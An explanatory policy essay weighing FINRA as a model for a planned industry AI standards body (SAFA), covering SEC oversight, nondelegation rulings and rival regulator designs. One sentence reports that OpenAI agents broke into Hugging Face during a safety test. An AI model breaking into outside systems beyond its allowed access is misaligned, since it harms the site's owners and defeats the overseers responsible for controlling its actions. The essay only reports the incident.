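# FINRA as the model for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

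## What was proposed, and what FINRA is

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a private standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in the autumn of 2026. It would set safety and security standards for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and for the companies that build them. The first detailed account of the plan, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, appeared on 24 September 2026. The name and much of the plan are tentative.

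The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA appeals to people who want rules for AI but doubt that a government office could hire the people to write them. The industry pays for it and has people on its board, yet its decisions are binding. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had based a proposal on the same comparison in July. But FINRA works because of features such as legal authority, compulsory membership and the power to punish, and the founders of a new body can cite FINRA as their model without copying any of them.

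### Brokers, the SEC and FINRA

A brokerage firm buys and sells securities, chiefly shares and bonds, on behalf of customers. Many firms also trade with their own money, which is why American regulators call them "broker-dealers". The customer usually knows far less than the broker, and the broker often earns a commission on every trade, so there are many opportunities for abuse. A broker can steer a retired couple into a risky investment because it pays the broker more, make pointless trades to earn commissions, or steal the customer's money.

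In 1934, after the crash of 1929, Congress created a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to police the securities markets. The SEC leaves much of the work of overseeing brokers to self-regulatory organisations (SROs), which are private bodies that write and enforce rules for their own industry under the supervision of a government agency. A trade association with a code of conduct is not an SRO in this sense, because no agency approves its rules or hears appeals from its decisions.

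FINRA is the SRO for brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. According to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, FINRA is a non-profit membership organisation covering more than 3,000 firms and 630,000 registered representatives, the individuals who deal with customers. Members' fees fund it, and the SEC reviews changes to its rules. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, says the SEC "essentially farms out oversight to Finra".

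Most of FINRA's daily work is routine. Anyone who wants to sell securities to the public has to register and pass FINRA's qualifying exams. Its examiners visit member firms, read their books and correspondence, and check whether their sales practices follow the rules. Its software screens trading on the American stock markets for signs of manipulation. It keeps a public database where customers can look up a broker's disciplinary history and runs the arbitration system in which customers bring claims against their brokers. When it finds a violation, it can fine or suspend the firm or individual, or bar them from the business.

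The approval of new investment products is nearly missing from that list. FINRA hardly takes part in it, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. FINRA polices the conduct of sellers. Most of the AI bodies under discussion in 2026 would start by examining products before they go on the market, so even a faithful copy of FINRA would have to take on a job for which FINRA offers little precedent.

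### How the idea reached Washington

Before Hassabis's July essay, Mark Thomas had made a similar proposal in April 2026, and in June Google had published a policy paper proposing a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), an industry body under government supervision. Although Google owns DeepMind, FARO, the body in Hassabis's essay and SAFA are three separate designs.

The Trump administration began with a hands-off policy on AI. That changed with Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials and business leaders. A first executive order, in May, would have created some oversight of powerful new models without a licensing regime. OpenAI supported it, but the White House put it on hold after Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks lobbied against it, Semafor reported. 张, drawing on Politico, writes that a single phone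 call from Sacks persuaded Trump to cancel on the day of the signing ceremony. Trump later issued a milder order with a voluntary review system. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a framework under which the government asks companies to share previews of powerful models before releasing them.

Then, in June, a government export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules or protocol, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in early July, after negotiations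 and testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

These weeks explain much of the industry's sudden interest in a regulator, because a company can schedule a launch around a known test of known length but not around an order that arrives overnight. By the end of June some in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), and Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". The industry's motive is real, but it is a desire for predictability, and a company can want to know the rules in advance without wanting them to be strict.

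On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. It would be "a federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation", much like FINRA, and funded mostly by industry. The body would write testing protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that bear on national security. It would also decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks that it kept up to date. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them to be deployed in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

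Hassabis told Axios that he wanted this done in "months", with the body ideally at work before the end of the year. He had already spent months briefing the administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised the recommendations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then called for binding regulation through an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis and Amodei agreed that Washington should regulate their companies and differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

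Three days after the essay, on Friday 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the administration had a similar plan (the date comes from PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The plan would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC, as FINRA does. In the version that Claims Journal carried, the reporters could not establish what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC's role would be. The last gap is a large one because the SEC's expertise lies in securities markets, and nothing in the reported plan explained how it would judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good.

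Even so, the idea looked close to adoption for a few weeks. Fortune (2026) called it politically astute because an arm's-length body that began voluntarily and cost taxpayers nothing suited an administration that had ruled out licensing. The same article noted that critics had already raised FINRA's reputation for conflicts of interest. On 23 July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style regulator, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices then being made.

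### The draft order and why it stalled

The plan got as far as a draft executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen a draft calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. In mid-August, senior White House officials briefed Trump on a FINRA-style body and separately briefed Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Progress had stopped by 28 August at the latest, when *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly* (Hess, 2026) relayed reports of the stall.

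Accounts of the reason differ. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also on Wallstreetcn, cited public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both writers retold The Information's September report on SAFA, so neither account confirms the other.

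Trump and Zuckerberg spoke by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official told Business Insider that Zuckerberg had objected to the regulator. Another source, cited in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), said that Trump had placed the call and that Zuckerberg had not asked him to drop the plan, only to choose appointees who shared Zuckerberg's light-touch views. In an essay that August, Zuckerberg argued that any policy delaying a model's release, even by a month, would put America's lead over China at serious risk. The review that Hassabis had proposed was almost exactly a month long.

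The explanations are compatible, because outside opposition could have reduced support inside the administration. That apparently happened in May, when, according to Semafor's sources, Musk and others prevailed by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The published accounts do not show whether outside objections led to the August stall in the same way. In early September 张 still described the regulator as under discussion in the White House, which suggests that the drafting had stopped while the argument went on.

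By then, one camp wanted a body like FINRA. Sacks wanted one like the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, whose voluntary ratings tell audiences what a film contains. He likened a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would queue for approval. Constantin (2026) observed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the dispute was now over how much self-regulation to have. She saw a pattern in which binding reviews became voluntary after industry had been in touch with the White House. The sequence of events fits her description, at least from May onwards, but does not prove that the contacts caused the changes.

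### SAFA as reported

According to 李's retelling of a report in The Information, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, while the order was stalled, to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This changes how SAFA looks. On this account, the companies sought federal oversight, failed to get it, and then took up the work still open to them, which was setting standards.

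OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to an AFP story published by eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Coverage the next day, including CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), named the three companies and described the body as self-regulatory. The companies were under growing pressure. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open AI models. Amodei had also published a call to manage the speed of frontier development. On 24 September, The Information published the name SAFA and the outline of a plan.

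That outline gives SAFA four functions:

- It would support tests of a model by third parties before the developer deploys it.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the safety promises that each laboratory has already made voluntarily into common, specific practice.
- It would set the qualifications that independent auditors of models and laboratories must have.

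All four are standard-setting work. None requires SAFA to examine a model itself, and the working group had not decided whether it should. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the more complex tests ahead and wanted to add to its work, but they had not decided how the two bodies would divide the testing. SAFA would also set the threshold at which a model counts as frontier. The membership rules and senior appointments were undecided. The standards would be voluntary, according to now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan noted that the plan as reported set out no enforcement powers.

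Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint body for frontier safety, the Frontier Model Forum, so it is fair to ask what SAFA would add. The founders' answer seems to be that SAFA could act more forcefully and take a direct part in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum was unconvinced, and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about a risk by founding another institution. Graham Steele raised a different objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), which the Roosevelt Institute published the day before The Information's report. He argued from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. This objection also applies to Hassabis's standards body, but it applies more strongly to a scheme with no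 public overseer.

The administration moved further from the idea of a regulator. On 29 September it unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord between the White House and technology companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Zuckerberg had drafted the accord and that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is separate from SAFA, but telling companies to police themselves leaves room for a body like SAFA.

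Federal policy may shift again. A week later, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a new White House task force created to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Wiles, who had run AI policy in the White House and had the Treasury plan on her desk in July, is no longer chief of staff.

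As far as news coverage through November 2026 shows, the three companies had not launched SAFA, published a charter, named a chief executive or announced another member. They had not yet missed their own target of the end of 2026 or early 2027. It looked much less likely that a federally overseen body would be operating by the end of 2026, as Hassabis had hoped.

The two plans differ in the government's role. Hassabis asked for federal oversight, while SAFA as reported has none. They might be hard to tell apart in their first months, because Hassabis's scheme also begins with developers handing over their models voluntarily. But if a developer refused, the government could turn the request from Hassabis's standards body into a requirement. SAFA would have only the agreement of its three founders and whatever pressure they could put on a company that had never joined.

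## Legal authority and government supervision

FINRA is a private corporation, but it can fine other businesses and bar people from a profession, which ordinary private corporations cannot do. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the law that created the SEC. Under the Act, FINRA's predecessor had to register with the SEC before it could regulate anyone. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and can overturn its punishments.

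### Where FINRA's power comes from

Section 15A of the Act, which Congress added in 1938, lets an association of brokers apply to become a registered "national securities association". The SEC may register the association only if it finds that the association meets certain conditions. The association must be able to enforce the securities laws and its own rules against its members. Its rules must be designed to prevent fraud and protect investors, and they may not fix commissions or discriminate unfairly between customers or firms. The association must also give members a fair say in choosing its directors, divide its fees equitably and give accused firms a fair procedure.

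Section 19 also requires FINRA, once registered, to enforce the law and its own rules. If FINRA fails, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, remove its directors or cancel its registration. Another provision requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to be a member, so a broker generally cannot resign to avoid a FINRA rule and keep doing that business.

The history of one modest rule shows how the supervision works. In October 2015 FINRA published a nonbinding draft that would have required firms to ask customers for the name of a trusted contact, whom the firm could call if it suspected someone was exploiting an elderly customer. FINRA took comments, revised the text and in October 2016 filed it with the SEC under section 19(b), with a statement of the rule's purpose. The SEC then published the proposal for another round of comments.

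Under section 19(b), the SEC must approve a proposed rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act, and must reject it otherwise. The SEC has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer proceeding, and with all extensions the process can last 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC approved the trusted-contact rule in February 2017, and it took effect in February 2018. From then on, FINRA could punish a firm that made no reasonable effort to get the trusted contact's name.

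The change took 28 months from public draft to binding rule. New duties for firms normally go through this longer process. But new fees, interpretations of existing rules and internal administrative changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

Section 19(c) allows the SEC to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking, without waiting for FINRA to propose a change. The SEC rarely uses this power, but FINRA's staff draft every rule knowing that it could.

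The SEC can also review FINRA's punishments. FINRA must report each final sanction to the SEC, and the firm or broker then has 30 days to ask for a review. The SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel the sanction, or send the case back to FINRA. Anyone who loses at the SEC can go to a federal court of appeals. William Kielczewski made such an appeal in 2026, challenging an SEC order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, with FINRA on the other side.

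### Why the government must keep the last word

This supervision is partly a constitutional requirement. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not give regulatory power to a private body it does not supervise. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them. An industry may therefore help write its own rules as long as a public official decides whether they become law.

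Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, tested how far that principle applies to punishment. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged them unfair prices. It ordered the firm to cease and desist and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued that October, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA then concluded that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it opened a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm.

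Under FINRA's rules at the time, Alpine's expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. A brokerage firm can hardly survive months without doing business, so a later victory at the SEC might have been worthless. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The three judges agreed on that point but split 2–1 on FINRA's broader authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The majority let the rest of the enforcement process continue.

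In its petition to the Supreme Court, Alpine Securities (2025) asked whether FINRA's whole structure, including its discretion over whom to prosecute, violated the Constitution. According to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), the Justice Department opposed the petition and called the case an "especially poor vehicle for review", partly because Alpine had already won on nondelegation. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Meanwhile, FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

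Back in the trial court, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's lawsuit in April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts, finding that it is a private body "subordinate to the SEC" and that many of its actions have no legal effect without SEC approval. She ruled that the eighth count, which claimed a right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that Alpine planned another appeal.

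So FINRA won the larger dispute by pointing to its own lack of independence. The design of an AI regulator should take into account both that win and the one point FINRA lost. An order that stops a developer from releasing a model could do serious damage within weeks, much as expulsion would have done to Alpine. If a private body could issue such an order before any official had reviewed it, the developer could challenge it with the argument Alpine made.

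A second test involved the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private organisation that Congress put in charge of national rules on doping and track safety in 2020, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in November 2022. The FTC could approve or reject the authority's rules but could not change them, and the court thought this left the private body in charge. Within six weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules.

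In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended arrangement for writing rules but held that the authority still had too much freedom to investigate and punish people before the FTC became involved. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits, which cover other states, disagreed and let the law stand. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider. It had just upheld a scheme in which a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission run a telephone subsidy fund, reasoning that the commission keeps control of the decisions.

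These cases leave some uncertainty about how much supervision is enough. An AI body modelled on FINRA would face fairly low legal risk if its supervising agency approved every rule, could rewrite any of them and could review severe sanctions before they took effect. The risk would be much higher if the agency only observed.

FINRA's opponents also rely on the Appointments Clause, under which the president, usually with the Senate's consent, must appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. Andrews and Morgan (2026) made this argument in Kielczewski's case in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur*. Two weeks later, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates against regulation, applied the argument to AI in a commentary. It argued that FINRA is unconstitutional because it examines firms and enforces federal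 law without any properly appointed officers, and that an AI version would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

Howell had rejected the same argument in April, and the majority in the Alpine appeal had not ruled on it. It is a minority position for now, but challenges to FINRA continue. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026) describes another, which a trial judge left to the Fourth Circuit. The two constitutional objections also create conflicting demands for a designer, because too much independence from the government exposes the body to a nondelegation challenge, while too close a resemblance to a government agency exposes it to the objection that the president did not appoint its board.

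### How closely the SEC watches

Since 2010, the law has required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every three years on the SEC's oversight of FINRA.

The GAO's first report, in 2012, found that the SEC regularly inspected some of FINRA's regulatory programmes but paid little or no attention to other parts of the organisation, including its governance and executive pay. FINRA also had no practice of checking whether its existing rules were working, and the GAO recommended that the SEC encourage it to start. By 2018 the SEC was inspecting FINRA's governance, and the GAO found that these inspections followed the SEC's internal guidance. In 2021 the GAO was still recommending further steps to help the SEC meet its own oversight goals.

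The 2018 finding means only that SEC staff followed their own procedures, not that FINRA was well governed. Nearly eight decades after Congress passed the 1938 law, the SEC was still working out how to supervise America's best-known SRO. A new agency overseeing a new AI body would probably do worse at first. Even so, an auditor can find fault with the SEC's oversight only because Congress gave the SEC a duty to oversee, and nobody would have that duty towards SAFA.

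### Is SAFA an SRO?

The case against calling SAFA an SRO in FINRA's sense is short:

1. A rule binds a company that objects to it only if something other than the company's own consent gives the rule force.
2. FINRA's rules have that force because a statute stands behind them and the SEC approves them.
3. SAFA, as reported, has neither a statute nor a supervising agency.
4. SAFA's standards would therefore bind only companies that agreed to them, and SAFA would not be an SRO in FINRA's sense.

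The third premise depends on press accounts of an unfinished plan. The Information reported that the three companies were proceeding "without government oversight". now財經 described the body as free of *direct* government supervision, a slightly weaker claim. SAFA might still divide the testing with CAISI, but that would not by itself make SAFA answerable to CAISI, and none of the accounts describes an agency with the power to veto a SAFA standard.

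OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published three months before the company confirmed its part in SAFA, argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", and called for more than voluntary commitments. OpenAI can consistently hold that view and help to build SAFA as a stopgap, but by the paper's standard SAFA cannot be the final arrangement.

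Defenders of SAFA could answer that contracts are also binding. The founders could sign a membership agreement that requires them to follow SAFA's standards and accept arbitration or financial penalties if they break them. Courts enforce such agreements, and private bodies from sports leagues to stock exchanges have governed their members this way. A company that publicly promised to meet SAFA's standards but secretly ignored them might also face the FTC, which can act against deceptive business practices.

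A well-drafted contract could make voluntary commitments enforceable, which would be a real advance on the safety pledges the laboratories have already made. But it would bind only those who signed it, so it could do nothing about Meta or a new laboratory that chose not to join. The founders could also write themselves an easy exit, and only they could sue to enforce the contract. Three competitors may each have reasons to overlook another's breach, especially if they expect to need the same favour later.

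Contracts between competitors also raise an antitrust problem. If the three leading developers agreed on when a model may go on sale, or agreed to shun a company that broke their rules, a rival could accuse them of conspiring to restrain trade. The New York Stock Exchange faced such a claim in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), after it told its members to cut their telephone lines to two Texas securities firms and gave the firms no explanation or hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, even though it was registered under the Exchange Act, because nothing in the Act justified acting without a fair procedure. SAFA would not have even the partial protection of a statute. In its paper, OpenAI asked policymakers for "legal certainty" so that developers could work together on safety, which suggests that the company takes the risk seriously.

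*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes one way the president could help with that problem. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers. The agreement would create a "proto-SRO" with protection from antitrust liability. The proto-SRO would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government could then refuse to buy AI from companies that did not comply with them.

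The Act was used in roughly this way during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored an agreement under which companies coordinated the supply of medical equipment. The Act requires the president, or an official acting for him, to find that national defence is threatened, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. After Mythos, an administration could probably make that finding for AI.

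However, the agreement would still be voluntary, because the Act would protect companies that cooperate without compelling others to join them. The threat of losing government contracts would put some pressure on companies, but only on those that want the contracts. An executive order has similar limits. The president can direct federal agencies and decide how they spend money within the law, but he cannot create a private regulator whose rules bind every developer. The draft order that stalled in August could have started such a body but could not have given it FINRA's powers. A body under the Defense Production Act would also have officials at its meetings and need CAISI to approve its work, so SAFA could not use this route and still be the unsupervised body its founders were reportedly planning.

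Another reply is that Congress could pass a statute later, and a working body would be easier to recognise in law than one that existed only on paper. Under Section 15A, brokers likewise form an association first and then apply for registration. Congress has shown some interest. Senator Dave McCormick has backed the idea of a FINRA for AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor for AI legislation.

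Even on this reply, the argument holds for now. The reply also depends on a later Congress adopting SAFA in roughly the form its founders chose, and a Congress that took the problem seriously might prefer to start again. SAFA has no constitutional problem as planned, because the government would give it no power. But a statute that required every developer to follow whatever SAFA decided would conflict with the nondelegation doctrine, so SAFA would need a supervisor once the government gave it power.

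### Who should be in charge

The proposals that give the government a role differ on which part of it should hold the power and what that power should include. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) set out the FARO plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared Hassabis's and Amodei's positions.

| Design | Who would hold authority | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
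| Treasury plan, as reported | An independent regulator reporting to the SEC | Not reported |
| Thomas | An SRO under a supervising agency built from CAISI | Yes |
| Google (FARO) | An industry body under Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Unclear, though it would verify safety practices before launch |
| Hassabis | A standards body under federal oversight | Eventually, if the voluntary phase succeeded |
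| OpenAI | CAISI itself | No |
| Amodei | A federal agency like the aviation regulator | Yes, from the first day |
| SAFA, as reported | Its founding companies | No such power reported |

No agency has more experience supervising an SRO than the SEC, which is a large advantage. But other federal agencies also have explicit statutory authority to supervise one. The horse-racing law is one example, and Congress has also put a private body for futures trading under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and one for the reliability of the electricity grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Fortune was therefore wrong when it wrote in July that only the SEC had this authority.

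The SEC's experience would not transfer easily. Thomas points out that, besides lacking technical expertise, the agency is not set up to handle the security clearances that tests for cyber and biological threats require. Congress would also have to write a new law for the SEC, as it would for any other agency, because the Exchange Act covers bodies such as exchanges, clearing agencies and associations of brokers, but not associations of AI developers. The SEC's appeal may have been political. Claims Journal reported that the plan was meant to appease both AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled hacking, and that both industries would help set the standards.

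Google named three departments without choosing between them, but its paper specified that the industry body would write and enforce binding rules under an agency's "ultimate veto". This is broadly the FINRA model. The paper's list of precedents is less careful. It includes the American Medical Association alongside FINRA and the grid authority, although membership of the association is voluntary and state boards decide who can practise medicine. If the association counts as a precedent, so does almost any professional society, and the comparison with FINRA means little.

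Thomas finds a problem with each candidate. He thinks the Energy Department would see every question as an energy question, the Treasury is too far from the technology, and the Commerce Department leans towards industry. He also considers the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission politically contentious and committees of several agencies cumbersome, and he warns that a new agency could take years to create.

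He settles on CAISI, which already has the core expertise, but he would split it. The staff who evaluate models before release would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body with no regulatory role, and form the core of a new supervising agency inside the Commerce Department. Work on technical standards and foreign models would stay at NIST. The new agency would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, punish the SRO if it neglected its duties and decide which developers were large enough to be covered. If the SRO failed to produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could impose its own.

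Thomas wants the AI supervisor to have more power over standards than the supervisor in either of his models. The energy commission can order the grid authority to propose a standard on a subject but, by his account, can do little if the proposal is poor. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. The AI supervisor would be able to do both, so the industry would always have a reason to write a decent rule before the supervisor wrote one.

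OpenAI would also build on CAISI, but without the SRO. CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own legal authority, and the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a launch. If it missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up. Congress could relax the rules without repealing anything by underfunding the agency and letting the deadlines pass. The developer would still have to publish the findings and explain its response, which could embarrass a company that released a model against advice, though embarrassment is a much weaker sanction than a refusal.

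Amodei's plan avoids this gap because his agency could block dangerous models as soon as it opened. The plan's difficulty is political. In May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that nobody there wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026), and the administration has since moved further from regulation. By September Amodei, whose company had wanted the strongest regulator, was calling on companies to coordinate testing and auditing among themselves, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The body he was helping to plan would be the weakest of the proposed regulators.

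### An SRO or an ordinary agency

Thomas admits that an agency could in principle do everything an SRO does. Congress could let an agency pay market salaries, charge the industry to cover its costs, skip the slower steps of federal rulemaking and put industry experts on its committees. But he argues that Congress does not do this in practice. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much. He says that when Congress wants a regulator with industry expertise and speed, it sets up an SRO.

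Thomas also argues that any agency will follow the politics of the day, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. That power does not extend to the board of a private SRO. Thomas proposes that the board's members serve staggered terms of more than four years and that only the board be able to dismiss them.

The argument about salaries is his best. The claim that Congress has never given an agency these advantages is too strong if it means any one of them alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, funds itself with fees from the banks and sets its own pay scales. OpenAI's paper proposes that CAISI use the flexible hiring rules that Congress allowed for its semiconductor programme. Neither example involves salaries near $1 million, but they suggest that the difference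 between an agency and an SRO is a matter of degree.

An SRO's speed is more doubtful. It can draft rules quickly, but it must then wait for its supervisor to review them, and the constitutional cases make that wait hard to avoid. The trusted-contact rule took 28 months, during which an AI laboratory might release several generations of models. Thomas's deadlines would help, and so would a law that let technical changes to tests take effect on filing, as FINRA's fees do. However, a change to a test can decide whether a model reaches the market.

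One of the usual reasons for having an SRO, an industry too large for the government to examine easily itself, is also missing in frontier AI. FINRA oversees far more firms and brokers than the SEC's own staff could easily examine, while the Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier laboratories. It suggests that the government could assess so few laboratories faster and more independently than private assessors could. A government team would still have to attract engineers, but it would need dozens or hundreds rather than thousands.

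The weakest part of Thomas's case is the promise of independence from the president. FINRA survived Alpine's lawsuit because Howell found it subordinate to the SEC in all respects. An AI body would need to be subordinate too, and its supervisor would answer to the president. Thomas proposes limits on the supervisor, which could edit rules only within defined subjects, would have to give reasons and would face review in court. These limits would slow down a president who wanted to control the body. But each one also makes the SRO look more like the unsupervised private regulator that the nondelegation doctrine forbids, and the Washington Legal Foundation objects to precisely this kind of board, which the president can neither appoint nor remove. An SRO might give AI regulation some independence from the president, but probably less than Thomas hopes.

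## Membership and the definition of a frontier developer

FINRA's membership requirement comes from the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a section of the Exchange Act. A firm that wants to deal in securities must register with the SEC, and the registration takes effect only once the firm has joined a registered securities association. After that, the firm cannot legally trade securities or solicit trades unless it is a member. FINRA is the only association open to ordinary brokers, so a firm that deals with the public must belong to it. The main exception covers firms that trade only on a stock exchange of which they are members, and the SEC can grant others.

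Until 1983, a broker could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead of joining FINRA's predecessor. The predecessor attracted members with a commercial advantage, since its rules could forbid them to give non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. When Congress made membership compulsory, brokers already had a right to join. Under the U.S. Code's conditions for securities associations, FINRA must admit any registered broker without a disqualifying record and follow a fair procedure before refusing an applicant. Its rules may not burden competition more than the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act require.

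SAFA's three founders had not settled its membership rules when The Information described the plan. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported that a White House official counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March 2026. By that count, at least two labs would be outside SAFA when it opened.

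### Three members instead of three thousand

FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025. The median firm has 12 representatives, and 2,832 firms have 150 or fewer. The 155 largest firms employ about 83% of all representatives, so they matter far more to FINRA than the rest do, but FINRA could operate without any one of them.

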